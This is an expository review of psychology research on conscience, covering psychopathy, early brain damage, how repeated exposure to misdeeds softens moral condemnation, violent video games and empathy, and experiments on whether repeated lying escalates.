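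Adoption studies separate the parents who supply the genes from those who raise the child. In 2016, Luke Hyde and colleagues reported on 561 children adopted soon after birth. The more antisocial the birth mother had been, the more callous-unemotional behaviour the child tended to show at 27 months, even though they had little or no contact. Observers had also recorded how much positive reinforcement, such as praise, the adoptive mother gave when the child was 18 months old. The more she gave, the weaker the link between the birth mother's behaviour and the child's. *Psychopathy to Altruism* reports that high levels of reinforcement completely offset the inherited risk.

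*Conduct disorders and psychopathy in children and adolescents* describes another study of adopted children that fits Kochanska's theory well. Fearless birth mothers tended to have children who were fearless at 18 months, and these children tended to be more callous at 27 months. But if the adoptive mother was very positive towards the child, fearlessness was less likely to lead to callousness.

Adoptive mothers share no genes with the children, so inherited warmth can't explain these results. The children may still have influenced the mothers, since a toddler who smiles back is easier to praise. Birth mothers provide the womb as well as the genes, so a mother's stress or drug use in pregnancy could also affect the child. The most serious limitation is that the children were only 27 months old, and many children that age don't yet clearly feel guilt. The research therefore shows that good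 parenting can offset an early risk, but not that it will give these children a normal conscience as adults.

Most children are raised by their biological parents, so genes and parenting can affect them in the same direction. In *Associations between parental psychopathic traits, parenting, and adolescent callous-unemotional traits*, Dotterer, Burt and colleagues (2021) studied 550 adolescent twins. Parents with more of the emotional traits of psychopathy, such as shallow feeling, tended to have children who were more callous, and to treat them more harshly and with less warmth.

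### Psychopathy and moral judgement

Psychopathy is the nearest known condition to having no conscience. It is a personality disorder that combines callousness, shallow feeling and lack of guilt with impulsive and antisocial behaviour. Researchers usually diagnose it with the Psychopathy Checklist, developed by the psychologist Robert Hare. An assessor scores 20 items from 0 to 2, using an interview and the person's records. Only some items concern remorse or empathy, while others cover matters such as juvenile crime and poor self-control, so two people with the same total may differ considerably in how much conscience they have.

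Children with strong callous-unemotional traits resemble adult psychopaths in many ways. However, Viding and McCrory (2017) do not call them psychopaths in *Understanding the development of psychopathy*, because the traits are not fixed in childhood and many outcomes remain possible.

The British psychologist James Blair offered an influential explanation in 1995. Some animals stop attacking when their opponent shows a sign of submission. Blair proposed that people have a similar mechanism, which makes another person's distress unpleasant to them. A small boy who hits his sister and sees her cry feels bad, and after this has happened a few times, the thought of hitting her makes him feel bad too. A boy without the mechanism doesn't feel bad when she cries, so he doesn't learn to feel bad about hitting her. He can be told that hitting is wrong, but he will see this as a rule like any other.

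Blair predicted that psychopaths would treat moral offences as mere breaches of convention, which are wrong only if an authority forbids them. He tested ten psychopaths and ten other offenders in British high-security hospitals. The psychopaths did not distinguish the two kinds of offence, but they treated breaches of convention like moral offences, the reverse of what he expected. *Psychopaths and blame* reports that they tended to say no offence was acceptable, even if an authority permitted it. Blair suggested that they were trying to show they had learned society's rules. That is plausible for people hoping to leave a secure hospital, but it would mean the test measured how they wanted to appear. They also referred to the victim's welfare less often than the other offenders in explaining their answers, which fits his theory better.

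In a 2012 study, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tried to remove the temptation to look good. They told 109 prisoners that half of the acts on a list would be wrong even if there were no rule against them, and asked which ones, so that condemning everything wouldn't help. Prisoners with high psychopathy scores did about as well as the rest. Some components of psychopathy predicted performance, as did intelligence, but the researchers concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

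Experiments with moral dilemmas have also given conflicting results. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* lists four studies in which psychopathy made no difference and three in which it made people more willing to sacrifice one person for several others. In its own experiment, people with strong psychopathic traits judged the sacrifices much as others did, but more often said they would carry them out. This may help to explain the conflict, since researchers may find a difference when they ask participants whether they would make a sacrifice but not when they ask whether it is acceptable.

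A total psychopathy score may also hide differences between traits. In *Rational, emotional, or both?*, offenders' emotional deficits were associated with more reluctance to sacrifice anyone, while their manipulative and antisocial traits were associated with less, though only when the researchers added information about the emotions of the people involved. Dilemmas about killing may also be the wrong test of Blair's theory, which is about other people's distress. In *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, members of the public who were high in psychopathy were more accepting of making someone afraid, but judged physical harm much as other people did.

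Even when people high in psychopathy give different moral answers from others, it isn't obvious what has gone wrong. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an online study that asked some people whether an act was acceptable to them and others whether society would accept it. Participants high in psychopathy seemed both to misjudge society's standards and to hold different ones of their own, and only the misjudgment is a failure of moral knowledge.

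Reviews of this research have found little sign of a general moral deficit. Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld combined the available studies in 2018 and found correlations below .2 between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement. Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues concluded in 2020 that research using the Psychopathy Checklist does not support the popular view that psychopaths have no conscience. Most of the tests in these reviews concern judgement, though, and a person could pass them all without ever feeling guilty, so there is much less evidence against a deficit in feeling.

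### Whether psychopaths can feel what they usually don't

Many experiments have found that psychopaths respond weakly to other people's pain. *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* argues that these results don't show whether psychopaths could respond more strongly. In most of the experiments, people just look at pictures while a machine records their reactions. A psychopath may react weakly only because he isn't paying attention to the victim or doesn't care to respond.

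In 2013, Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other men as they watched clips of one hand touching another, sometimes affectionately and sometimes painfully. The researchers later touched the men's own hands in similar ways. When the men just watched the clips, the brain regions that were active during their own experience responded less in the psychopathic offenders than in the other men. The difference was much smaller when the researchers asked them to feel what the person in the clip was feeling.

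So these men had not lost the response altogether. But brain activity is indirect evidence of feeling, and *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* describes the interpretation as somewhat speculative for this reason. The men may have imagined the sensation of a slap without caring that someone else had been slapped. The experiment did not test their responses to harm they had done to others, so it provides little evidence about guilt. A conscience that responded only when prompted would also be of limited use, because people are unlikely to prompt it when they are about to steal something.

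Training psychopaths to attend to their victims might help, but only if they are able to respond and usually don't. The scans make that possibility worth testing, though researchers would still have to show that the response eventually came without instructions and changed how the men behaved.

Psychopathy is not good evidence that ordinary people have an innate conscience. A child born deaf will not pick up spoken English, which shows that learning English by ear requires hearing, not that English is innate. In the same way, some children may lack a feeling that others need to acquire a conscience. Blair's theory combines an innate reaction to distress with moral learning that depends on it. The theory also gives no reason to think that repeated wrongdoing stops conscience responding, because the children it describes responded weakly from the start.

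### Brain damage in infancy and in adulthood

Doctors have long known that damage to the front of the brain can make a considerate adult irresponsible and tactless. Many such patients can still say what the right thing to do is. In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues at the University of Iowa described two young adults who had suffered similar damage as infants. One was a 20-year-old woman who had been run over by a vehicle at 15 months. The other was a 23-year-old man who had had a tumour removed at three months.

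Both seemed to recover well, had normal intelligence, and grew up in stable families with siblings who behaved normally. Yet the woman stole from her family and from shops, lied constantly, and later neglected her baby. The man stole, was reckless with money, and took no responsibility for a child he had fathered. Neither showed much sign of guilt.

Unlike patients injured as adults, these two also reasoned poorly about moral dilemmas. They mostly considered how to avoid punishment, as children under ten often do. Anderson suggested that the damage had prevented them from learning moral and social rules, whereas patients injured later had already learned them. This fits the view that emotion helps children acquire moral knowledge, which they can keep even if they later lose some of that emotion.

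Two patients can show that such an outcome is possible, but not how common it is. If only 22% of infants with this kind of damage developed serious moral problems, two chosen at random would both have them about one time in 20. These two were not chosen at random, since a person who behaves normally has little reason to see a neurologist about an injury from infancy. Their injuries were also different, and an accident or operation so early in life can change how parents treat a child.

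In 2014, Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues provided somewhat better evidence by comparing patients injured while growing up with patients injured as adults. Those with early injuries were more willing to approve of breaking moral rules or hurting people for their own benefit, while those injured as adults rejected such acts as firmly as healthy people did. The groups were still small because injuries confined to this part of the brain are rare in childhood.

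Psychopaths have no such obvious injury, so these cases don't explain psychopathy. They also don't show that the front of the brain contains an innate moral faculty, because damage there affects planning, learning from punishment and impulse control as well.

Later damage may still affect how much people mind hurting others. *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy* reports on dementia patients, some of whom had lost tissue in the part of the frontal lobes just above the eyes. In an experimental task, the patients who were less averse to harming others tended to be rated as more callous. The callous patients were also slightly less averse to harming themselves, so part of the change may be a general indifference to harm. Most of the patients presumably had an ordinary conscience for decades before the disease began, but nobody had given them the task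 while they were healthy, so it is impossible to say how much feeling each had lost.

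## Does repeatedly hearing about or watching wrongdoing weaken the moral response?

Most people hear about far more wrongdoing than they commit, and they often hear about the same scandal several times. Psychologists have tested whether this dulls the moral response, mostly by showing people a description of a misdeed more than once and asking how wrong it is. Repetition makes people slightly more lenient towards that misdeed. It is harder to test whether they also become less sensitive to other wrongs, and most of the evidence comes from research on violent video games.

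### The moral repetition effect

In *The Moral Repetition Effect* (2022), Daniel Effron, a psychologist at London Business School, reported seven experiments with 3,301 people of 55 nationalities. Participants read short descriptions of misdeeds and later rated those misdeeds and new ones. The descriptions covered business scandals, the sharing of fake news, everyday wrongs, and violations of the moral foundations that Haidt and Joseph consider innate. People rated a misdeed as less unethical and less deserving of punishment if they had already read the same description. Effron calls this the moral repetition effect.

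The effect is small. In the two experiments with headlines about corporate wrongdoing, participants judged familiar misdeeds about 3 points less harshly than new ones on a scale from 0 to 100. That is a quarter of the standard deviation of the difference across participants. If these differences were normally distributed, about 60% of participants were more lenient towards the familiar misdeeds and about 40% were harsher.

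Effron argues that repeatedly encountering a misdeed dulls the feelings on which people base their moral judgements. Repetition could also make people harsher, by making the misdeed seem more important. But his participants reported less negative feeling about familiar misdeeds, and the less they felt, the less harshly they judged. This correlation alone is weak evidence that dulled feelings cause milder judgements, because people may also feel less upset about an act once they have decided that it isn't so bad.

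A further experiment provides better evidence, because the moral repetition effect disappeared when Effron told participants to base their judgements on reason rather than emotion. If repetition had changed their moral standards, or convinced them that the acts did little harm, they should have remained lenient when they reasoned about them. It seems more likely that only their feelings had faded. Effron also tested whether repetition makes a misdeed seem more common and therefore more acceptable, but found mixed support.

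### Two weeks of text messages

In these experiments, only minutes passed between the first reading and the rating. A habituated response tends to recover once the stimulus stops, so people might have been as angry as they were at first by the next day. Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023) tested this in *Repeatedly encountered descriptions of wrongdoing seem more true but less unethical* by sending headlines to the phones of 607 American adults during their daily lives.

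Participants received five headlines a day by text message for 15 days, all about corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. To encourage them to read each text, the researchers paid them to reply with a rating of how interesting it was. On the sixteenth day, participants rated eight false headlines from the texts and eight false headlines they had never received. They had seen each familiar headline 2, 4, 8 or 16 times, counting this final survey.

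Participants rated the misdeeds in the familiar headlines 79.40 out of 100 for unethicality on average, and those in the new headlines 80.85. This is about half the difference found in the laboratory. By the same calculation as before, about 55% of participants were more lenient towards the familiar misdeeds and 45% were harsher.

Condemnation fell with the logarithm of the number of views. Pillai and colleagues estimated a drop of 0.80 points for each unit of the natural logarithm, so the predicted rating after n views is roughly

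U(n) = U(1) − 0.80 · ln(n)

Each doubling of the number of views therefore lowers the rating by about 0.55 points, so seeing a headline a second time lowers it as much as going from 8 views to 16. This may explain why people in an earlier experiment of Effron's became more lenient between the first and second reading, but not noticeably more so between the second and sixth. The formula predicts a further drop of only 0.9 points between those later readings, which is easy to miss.

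The formula predicts that someone who read the same headline every day for 80 years, or about 29,000 times, would show a drop of about 8 points, from 81 to 73. That prediction isn't reliable, because the formula is based on only 16 views. Still, nothing in the data suggests that people were starting to stop caring. The average could hide a few participants who had stopped condemning a familiar misdeed, but it moved so little that there can't have been many.

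Whether the decline is habituation in the strict sense is less certain. Statistically, lower anger accounted for about two-thirds of the effect, and the misdeeds seeming less unusual accounted for about a sixth. But Pillai and colleagues point out that people may have become less angry because they had rationalised the misdeeds, which would be closer to finding an excuse than to habituation. Researchers could try to separate the two by testing for dishabituation, which here would mean that an unrelated shock made people angry about the old headline again. If that happened, rationalisation would be an unlikely explanation.

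The experiment also provides little evidence about recovery, beyond showing that the effect can last at least a day after the last text. Some headlines arrived on consecutive days at the end of the fortnight and others were spread across it. The researchers did not compare the two sets of headlines because they differed both in spacing and in how recently people had seen them. The effect may have been smaller than in the laboratory because participants' anger partly recovered between texts, or because they were distracted when they read them.

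Repetition also made the false headlines more believable. Participants rated the familiar ones 51 out of 100 for truth and the new ones 47. People presumably mind real wrongdoing more than invented wrongdoing, so believing the headlines more could have made participants harsher, but they became more lenient.

### An independent replication

Effron took part in all the research described so far, so it matters whether other researchers get the same result. Effron and Raj (2020) found that people condemn a falsehood less if they have seen it before. Orchinik, Bhui and Rand (2025), in *Replicability and generalizability of the repeated exposure effect on moral condemnation*, clearly replicated this finding using a larger and more recent set of fake news headlines. Their study was a registered report, meaning the journal reviewed the plan before they collected the data.

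Orchinik and colleagues also looked at whether asking people how accurate the headlines were would change the effect, since people who aren't thinking about truth may be less outraged by a lie. They found too little evidence to say whether it did.

Fake news is a special case, though, because people condemn it for being false. If repetition makes a false headline seem truer, people may object to it less because they half believe it, even if lying bothers them as much as ever. This explanation doesn't work for most of the misdeeds in Effron's experiments. The replication is therefore good evidence that repetition makes people more lenient about fake news, and somewhat weaker evidence that it dulls their feelings about wrongdoing in general.

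### When the same scandal comes from several sources

Outside an experiment, people usually hear about a scandal from several newspapers or friends. Brady and Effron (2025), in *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation*, argue that this has two opposing effects. Repetition still dulls people's feelings, but when they hear about a misdeed from many sources, they also infer that it is notorious and condemn it more because so many others do. Whether they end up harsher or more lenient depends on which effect is stronger.

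Researchers tested how repeatedly hearing about a misdeed affects moral judgement in five experiments with 3,939 people. In three of them, participants heard about each familiar misdeed from three news outlets or three social media users. Dulled feelings outweighed the impression of notoriety, and participants judged the familiar misdeeds more leniently. In another experiment, the researchers made the familiar misdeeds seem more notorious by telling participants that each had drawn more than a million negative reactions. Repetition still dulled participants' feelings, but it no longer made their judgements more lenient.

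So notoriety cancelled out the dulling but did not outweigh it, even with a million angry reactions. Their theory allows notoriety to outweigh it, perhaps when somebody who has barely thought about a misdeed discovers that the whole country is furious about it. But that would come from learning what other people think, which could happen the first time someone hears the news, and repetition itself would still make them feel less.

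The online supplement to *Affective And Cognitive Underpinnings of Moral Condemnation* includes the ratings from two of the experiments where dulled feelings won. Here they are alongside the earlier results:

| Study | How people met the misdeed again | Drop in condemnation, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Effron | Same headline, no information about who shared it | 3.1 |
| Pillai and colleagues | Same headline, by text message over 15 days | 1.4 |
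| Brady and Effron | Headlines from different news outlets | 1.9 |
| Brady and Effron | Same headline, from different social media users | 3.1 |

If several sources make a misdeed seem notorious, the drop should be smaller than when people learn nothing about who shared the headline. Brady and Effron found that it was smaller on average than in Effron's earlier experiments, but the difference only just reached statistical significance. The comparison is also imperfect, because Effron had told his earlier participants that the news was fake. When the sources were social media users, the drop was practically the same as in those experiments. The evidence that notoriety can stop people becoming more lenient comes mainly from the experiment with a million reactions.

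The researchers also expected the moral repetition effect to shrink if people imagined that their ratings would appear on social media, because they would want to look outraged. If anything, the effect was larger, at 3.9 points compared with 2.3 for people who thought their ratings were private.

### From one misdeed to another

The experiment with different news outlets suggests that moral leniency, like habituation, carries over to similar stimuli, at least between different outlets' headlines about the same misdeed. Leniency increased less than when the headline was identical each time. A difference that large would occur by chance a little less than once in 20 times. The outlets may also have made the misdeeds seem more notorious than the social media users did.

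None of these experiments can show whether people become more lenient about wrongdoing in general, because they compare each person's ratings of familiar misdeeds with the same person's ratings of new ones. If two weeks of texts about corporate wrongdoing had lowered participants' condemnation of every misdeed by 5 points, the difference between their ratings of familiar and new headlines would have stayed the same. Participants still gave new misdeeds 81 out of 100 after 75 such texts, which is reassuring, but nobody knows what they would have given them before. To detect a general decline, researchers would need a second group that received harmless texts, such as recipes or weather forecasts.

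### Violent video games

Research on violent media tests whether exposure to one kind of violence weakens people's response to another. Researchers have people play a violent game or watch a violent film, then measure how they respond to a different kind of violence, often real. They call a weakened response "desensitisation", and many attribute it to habituation.

In *The effect of video game violence on psychological desensitization* (2007), Carnagey, Anderson and Bushman had students (257, according to GameSpot's *Study*) play one of eight violent or nonviolent games for 20 minutes. The students then watched ten minutes of real violence, including shootings and prison fights. CBS News reported that players of violent and nonviolent games had similar heart rates and skin conductance right after playing, but that those who had played violent games reacted less to the film. In 2011, Christopher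 Engelhardt and colleagues reported a similar short-term effect on the brain's electrical response to violent pictures.

These experiments randomly assigned people to games, so the games probably caused the difference. But the violence may not have been the cause, because *Mortal Kombat* and *3D Pinball*, two of the games in the 2007 experiment, also differ in many other ways. *Kill the Enemy*, a 2025 review that describes the evidence on desensitisation as inconclusive, cites studies that compared violent and nonviolent versions of the same game. Those studies found no significant difference in heart rate or skin conductance.

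The effects may also be brief. *The Myth of Blunted Gamers* (Kühn, Kugler and colleagues, 2018) reports that people in the experiments covered by two major meta-analyses played for an average of only 22 minutes. Someone who has just spent 20 minutes shooting people on a screen may be tense or still thinking about the game, and this could change how he reacts to a film without affecting him the following week.

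Comparing regular players with other people avoids that problem, but people who are less bothered by violence may be more likely to play violent games. The results also conflict. PsyPost's *People who frequently play Call of Duty show neural desensitization* describes a study in which frequent players' brains responded no more strongly to painful pictures than to painless ones. But Gao, Pan and colleagues (2017), in *Long-Time Exposure to Violent Video Games Does Not Show Desensitization*, scanned 18 players and 17 non-players and found no significant difference in their responses to other people's pain. Szycik, Mohammadi and colleagues (2017), in *Lack of Evidence That Neural Empathic Responses Are Blunted in Excessive Users*, reached a similar conclusion after comparing 15 heavy players with a matched group.

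Such small studies can easily miss a real effect. One meta-analysis put the effect of violent games on empathy and desensitisation at about 0.4 standard deviations. If that is right, a study with groups of 18 and 17 people would detect it only about one time in five.

### Weeks of play

To find out whether violent games have a lasting effect, researchers have to assign them to people who don't normally play and test those people before and after. Kühn and colleagues did this with 90 adults. One group was asked to play the violent game *Grand Theft Auto V* for half an hour a day for eight weeks, another was asked to play *The Sims 3*, a game about everyday life, and a third played nothing. The researchers scanned participants' brains while showing them pictures of hands getting hurt, such as by a knife slipping while someone cut a cucumber. They found no sign that the violent game had weakened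 the brain's response to these pictures, either right after the eight weeks or two months later.

The researchers overstated this result when they called it strong evidence against the claim that violent games blunt empathy. They did not control how much people actually played, and a player of *Grand Theft Auto V* can spend hours driving without hurting anyone.

Lengersdorff, Wagner and colleagues (2023) fixed both problems in *Neuroimaging and behavioral evidence that violent video games exert no negative effect*. They had 89 young men with little experience of violent games play modified versions of *Grand Theft Auto V* for seven hours over two weeks. One group had to kill as many characters as possible, and each player killed 2,845 on average. The other group played a nonviolent version and photographed the characters instead.

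Before and after the two weeks, each man watched someone he believed was another participant receive electric shocks, some painful and some not. He rated how much each shock hurt the other person and how unpleasant it was to watch. The researchers measured empathy by how much higher these ratings were for painful shocks. Compared with the photographers, the men who had killed characters lost about 1.6 points out of 100 on the first measure and 0.9 on the second. The data were 3.1 times as likely if the violent game had no effect on the first measure as if it reduced it, and 7.7 times as likely for the second. Afterward, the men who had played the violent game also found violent pictures no less unpleasant than the photographers did.

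The first of these ratios is only just above 3, the usual minimum for counting as evidence. The second is more convincing, partly because the men's ratings of unpleasantness were so consistent between sessions. The brain scans add little, because a man's brain response in the first session barely predicted his response in the second. This is also a reason to be cautious about the study by Kühn and colleagues, which relied entirely on scans.

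Together, the two studies make it unlikely that playing violent games for a few weeks has a lasting effect on adults' empathy as large as the meta-analysis suggested. They don't exclude a smaller effect, or a larger one in children or in people who have played for years. Lengersdorff and colleagues point out that regular players can spend 16 hours on games in two weeks, more than twice as long as the men in the experiment did. Several meta-analyses have found small harmful effects on empathy and aggression, though critics attribute these findings to selective reporting.

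Even a clear loss of feeling in these experiments would not show that people had become more tolerant of cruelty. The researchers measured sweating, heart rate, brain activity and sympathy for someone in pain, but did not ask participants whether hurting people was wrong. A paramedic can get used to the sight of blood and still think stabbing someone is as wrong as before. Players also know that nobody is getting hurt, so a weaker reaction to violence in a game may be a correct response to fiction.

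To test whether watching wrongdoing makes people more tolerant of it, researchers could randomly assign people to months of news about either real cruelty or something harmless, then ask both groups to judge cruel acts new to them. They should repeat the test some months after the news stops to see whether any increase in tolerance lasts.

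## Does doing wrong repeatedly make it easier?

Reading about the same misdeed several times makes people judge it slightly less harshly. Committing a misdeed repeatedly could have a larger effect, because the person profits from it and has to find some way of living with it. Researchers can't easily follow embezzlers from their first theft, so they give volunteers dozens of small chances to cheat in a single session and see whether the cheating increases. It increased in some of these experiments but stayed level or fell in others. Several famous findings about dishonesty have failed to replicate, so the positive results need careful checking.

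### Lying about a jar of pennies

*The brain adapts to dishonesty* (Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known experiment. Volunteers looked for three seconds at a photograph of a glass jar holding between £15 and £35 in pennies, then advised a partner how much money was in it, and repeated this with other jars. The partner was really working for the researchers. The volunteers believed that the partner expected honest advice and that the partner thought accuracy paid them both equally.

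The payment rules changed from one block of trials to the next, and only the participant knew them. In one block, exaggerating earned the participant more at the partner's expense. In another it benefited both, and in a third it benefited the partner at the participant's expense.

The researchers measured lying without asking anyone to lie or to admit to it. They included a baseline block in which accurate advice paid best for both people, and treated the participant's answers in it as honest. Each block had 60 trials, with the same 30 jars shown twice. If someone said £20 for a jar in the baseline block and £27 for the same jar when exaggerating paid, the researchers counted the extra £7 as a lie. Honest guesses also vary, so this figure is only approximate for any one jar.

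Among the 55 people in the analysis, the average lie was £7.11 when it hurt the partner and £12.84 when it helped both. Both kinds of lie grew over the 60 trials. On average, participants didn't exaggerate when doing so cost them money, and this didn't change. Even at the end of a block, the average lie was well short of the largest possible.

Participants got no feedback during the task and knew that one randomly chosen trial would decide their pay, so they weren't lying more to keep up the excitement of watching their winnings grow. Garrett and colleagues ran a second experiment with 25 people, in which a lie benefited either the participant or the partner without affecting the other. Sometimes the profitable lie was to understate the figure. Lies people told for themselves grew, while lies for the partner stayed roughly constant. Tiredness or a drift towards bigger numbers would have affected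 both.

### What the amygdala can and can't show

Twenty-five of the 55 participants did the first experiment in a brain scanner. The researchers examined regions that earlier studies had linked to emotion, mostly the amygdala, a pair of small structures deep in the brain. When lying helped the participant and hurt the partner, a lie of a given size came with a weaker response late in the block than early in it (p = 0.027). This did not happen when lying cost the participant money. The more the response per pound of lying fell from one trial to the next, the more the following lie tended to grow (p = 0.021).

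The amygdala responds to fear and to anything else that stands out, as well as to guilt, so a weakening response doesn't show that guilt fades with each lie, though people often summarise the finding that way. A participant might be nervous at first that the researchers will catch him, and relax when nothing happens. His amygdala response could then weaken even if he had never felt guilty. Garrett and colleagues describe the link to emotion as speculation.

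Activity in the region fell over the block only in relation to the size of the lies. The second result depends on dividing the response by the size of the lie. This is a problem because if every lie produced the same response, a lie twice as large would have half the response per pound, even though nothing had weakened. When the researchers paired each person's scans with somebody else's lies, the pattern rarely appeared, so the division alone probably doesn't explain it.

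The scanner results are fairly fragile. If the true effect is the same size as the measured one (p = 0.027), another study of 25 people would have only about a 60% chance of reaching significance.

Garrett and colleagues also cite an experiment from the 1960s in which students took either a placebo or a drug that mildly dampens bodily arousal. Those who responded to the drug were twice as likely to cheat in an exam as those who took the placebo. This is better evidence that arousal holds people back, although students who respond to the drug may differ from those who don't. It still doesn't show whether the arousal was guilt or fear.

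### Excuses that grow with the offence

A different explanation is moral disengagement, Bandura's term for the excuses people use to avoid condemning themselves. People may tell themselves that the act served a good purpose or that others do worse. They may also play down their own part by saying that the boss ordered it or that everyone was involved.

Bandura also thought that disengagement could happen gradually. A person excuses a small wrong, feels less self-reproach, and moves on to a larger one, until he feels little distress at doing what he would once have found unacceptable. Unlike habituation, this requires some reasoning, even if careless. An excuse can also cover an act the person has never committed before. For example, a clerk who invents taxi fares because he has decided that his employer owes him money can use the same excuse to steal a laptop.

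Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues tested the idea in *The slippery slope* (2015). In one experiment, the reward for cheating rose over several rounds, either gradually or in one jump. By the last round, both groups could earn the same amount by cheating, but those whose reward had risen gradually cheated more. Lisa Ordóñez explained in UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Caution small ethical lapses lead to a slippery slope* that people tell themselves nobody got hurt or that everyone does it, and then feel fine about doing something slightly worse.

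In another of the experiments, 92 participants judged 50 times which side of a box contained more dots. For one group, chances to profit from a wrong answer became gradually more common. The other group got them abruptly in the last five rounds. Just before those rounds, participants rated how much they agreed with excuses, such as that nobody should be held responsible for a mistake when the dots vanish so quickly. The gradual group accepted more of these excuses, and people who accepted more of them cheated more. However, the gradual group had also had more practice at cheating, so the practice, rather than the small steps, may explain the difference.

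The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes an experiment in which researchers prevented cheating by having people think about risks and bad outcomes just beforehand. This suggests that people who have begun to do wrong can stop. It doesn't show that conscience stops them, since thinking about risk may just make them more afraid.

Some researchers have looked for a gradual slide into wrongdoing and not found one. Jacobs's *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior* describes four experiments suggesting that people are more likely to become corrupt abruptly than gradually. The Association for Psychological Science's *Crimes and misdemeanors* calls the evidence mixed, because after a minor lapse some people go on to worse ones while others try to make up for it.

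### Cheating every time

None of these experiments tested whether people reach a point where they stop being honest altogether. Crystal Reeck and Dan Ariely looked for that point in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions* (2025). Over 100 trials, participants reported which of two sides had more dots. Choosing one side always paid 5 cents and choosing the other paid half a cent, whether or not the answer was right. When the low-paying side had more dots, participants had to choose between honesty and money.

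They counted someone as a continuous cheater if he gave the higher-paying answer on the last 10% of these dilemmas and on every trial in between. They admit the 10% is arbitrary. They also applied the definition to data from earlier experiments, including those of Welsh and colleagues and one in which a rigged slot machine made people win or lose $2.50 before each of four rounds.

| Situation | People | Share who cheated continuously |
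|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 36 | 52.8% |
| Experiment 2 | 78 | 19.2% |
| Experiment 3, running total of earnings on screen | 40 | 45.0% |
| Experiment 3, running count of left and right answers on screen | 39 | 10.3% |
| Slot machine always won, fourth round | 42 | 26.2% |
| Slot machine always lost, fourth round | 47 | 66.0% |
| Chances to cheat appeared abruptly | 46 | 6.5% |
| Chances to cheat increased gradually | 46 | 26.1% |

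The rates vary a great deal. The first experiment may have had more continuous cheaters than the second because 14 of its displays had equal numbers of dots on both sides. People could start by favouring the profitable side when there was no right answer, then go on to choose it when it was wrong. But the experiments differed in other ways too, and nobody tested this explanation.

Continuous cheating at the end of a task doesn't prove that a person has changed. Experiment 1 had 52 dilemmas, so the last 10% were about five. Someone who lies at random on 80% of dilemmas throughout will lie on five in a row with a probability of

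0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

so, leaving aside the trials in between, about a third of such people would count as having made a transition. Others were dishonest from the beginning. In Experiment 2, Reeck and Ariely could compare behaviour before and after the switch for only nine of the 15 continuous cheaters, presumably because the other six had cheated from the first opportunity.

Some people did seem to change. In Experiment 1, the people who became continuous cheaters lied on 29% of dilemmas before they switched, close to the 23% among everyone else. After the switch, their average response time on dilemmas fell from 0.66 seconds to 0.39. Reeck and Ariely think these people had stopped deliberating, which they interpret as moral disengagement. But they could also have answered faster because pressing the same key every time doesn't require looking at the dots. Their answers sped up just as much on trials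 where the honest answer was also the profitable one.

### Paying to avoid temptation

Experiment 2 included a choice that may reveal more about conscience than the cheating does. After the first paid round, participants could keep the unequal payments for another 100 trials or switch to 2.5 cents for every answer, which removed any reason to lie. The higher-paying side had more dots on 60 of the trials, so the possible earnings were:

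- honest answers with unequal pay: 60 × 5¢ + 40 × 0.5¢ = $3.20
- the higher-paying answer every time: 100 × 5¢ = $5.00
- any answers with equal pay: 100 × 2.5¢ = $2.50

Choosing equal pay therefore cost even a completely honest person 70 cents, and it cost a continuous cheater $2.50. Yet 44 of the 78 participants chose it, including 32 of the 47 who had been fairly honest and five of the 15 continuous cheaters.

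Those five may have disliked cheating enough to give up money to stop, which would mean that cheating every time had not stopped their conscience responding. But some may just have wanted an easier task, or not worked out the cost. On average, participants guessed quite accurately how many trials favoured the higher-paying side, so they had the information to work out the cost, but they may not have done so. We can learn little from their honesty afterwards, because nobody could gain by lying under equal pay.

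### Seeing one's own answers

In Experiment 3, participants were randomly assigned to see either their total earnings or how many times they had answered left and right. The rate of continuous cheating was 45.0% among those who saw earnings and 10.3% among those who saw the counts. Someone who sees 70 answers on one side and 20 on the other is unlikely to miss the pattern, so inattention may be part of what makes repeated cheating easy. But the groups differed in whether they saw earnings as well as whether they saw counts, so watching money accumulate may have encouraged cheating as much as watching the counts discouraged it. The counts may also have reminded people that the researchers could see the pattern.

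Afterwards, the 22 continuous cheaters rated their own conduct as less ethical than the other participants rated theirs. The two groups did not differ reliably in how they judged a description of continuous cheating, or in how wrong they thought it was to steal paper from work. So the cheaters had apparently kept their standards, and any excuses they made had not fully convinced them. They resemble Aristotle's weak-willed person, who agrees with his critics, more than his self-indulgent person, who sees nothing wrong.

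The evidence about the cheaters' feelings is less clear. They expected to feel less ashamed of taking the paper than the other participants did. This could mean that cheating had dulled their shame, even about a different offence, but people who feel little shame may also be more likely to cheat. The researchers asked about shame only after the task, so they can't tell which explanation is right. The groups also differed on only this one of several questions about the paper, which makes a chance result more likely.

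### Experiments in which lying didn't grow

Evidence from the most common kind of lying experiment suggests that repetition does not generally wear honesty down. In these experiments, people roll a die or toss a coin in private, report the result, and earn more for some results than others. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combined 90 such studies, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. In a typical experiment with a maximum payment of $1, honest people would earn 50 cents on average and complete liars would earn $1. Participants earned about 62 cents, so they gave up roughly three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. The 2019 version of the paper reports that this preference for honesty holds even when people repeat the decision up to 50 times.

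Belot and Van de Ven (2019) add in *Is dishonesty persistent?* that the review found no clear trend towards more or less truthful reports in experiments with repeated decisions. The average could stay flat even if some people lied more over time and others lied less, and researchers can't rule this out because they can't see the dice rolls. Still, the lack of a clear trend counts against the idea that repeated chances to lie make most people steadily more dishonest.

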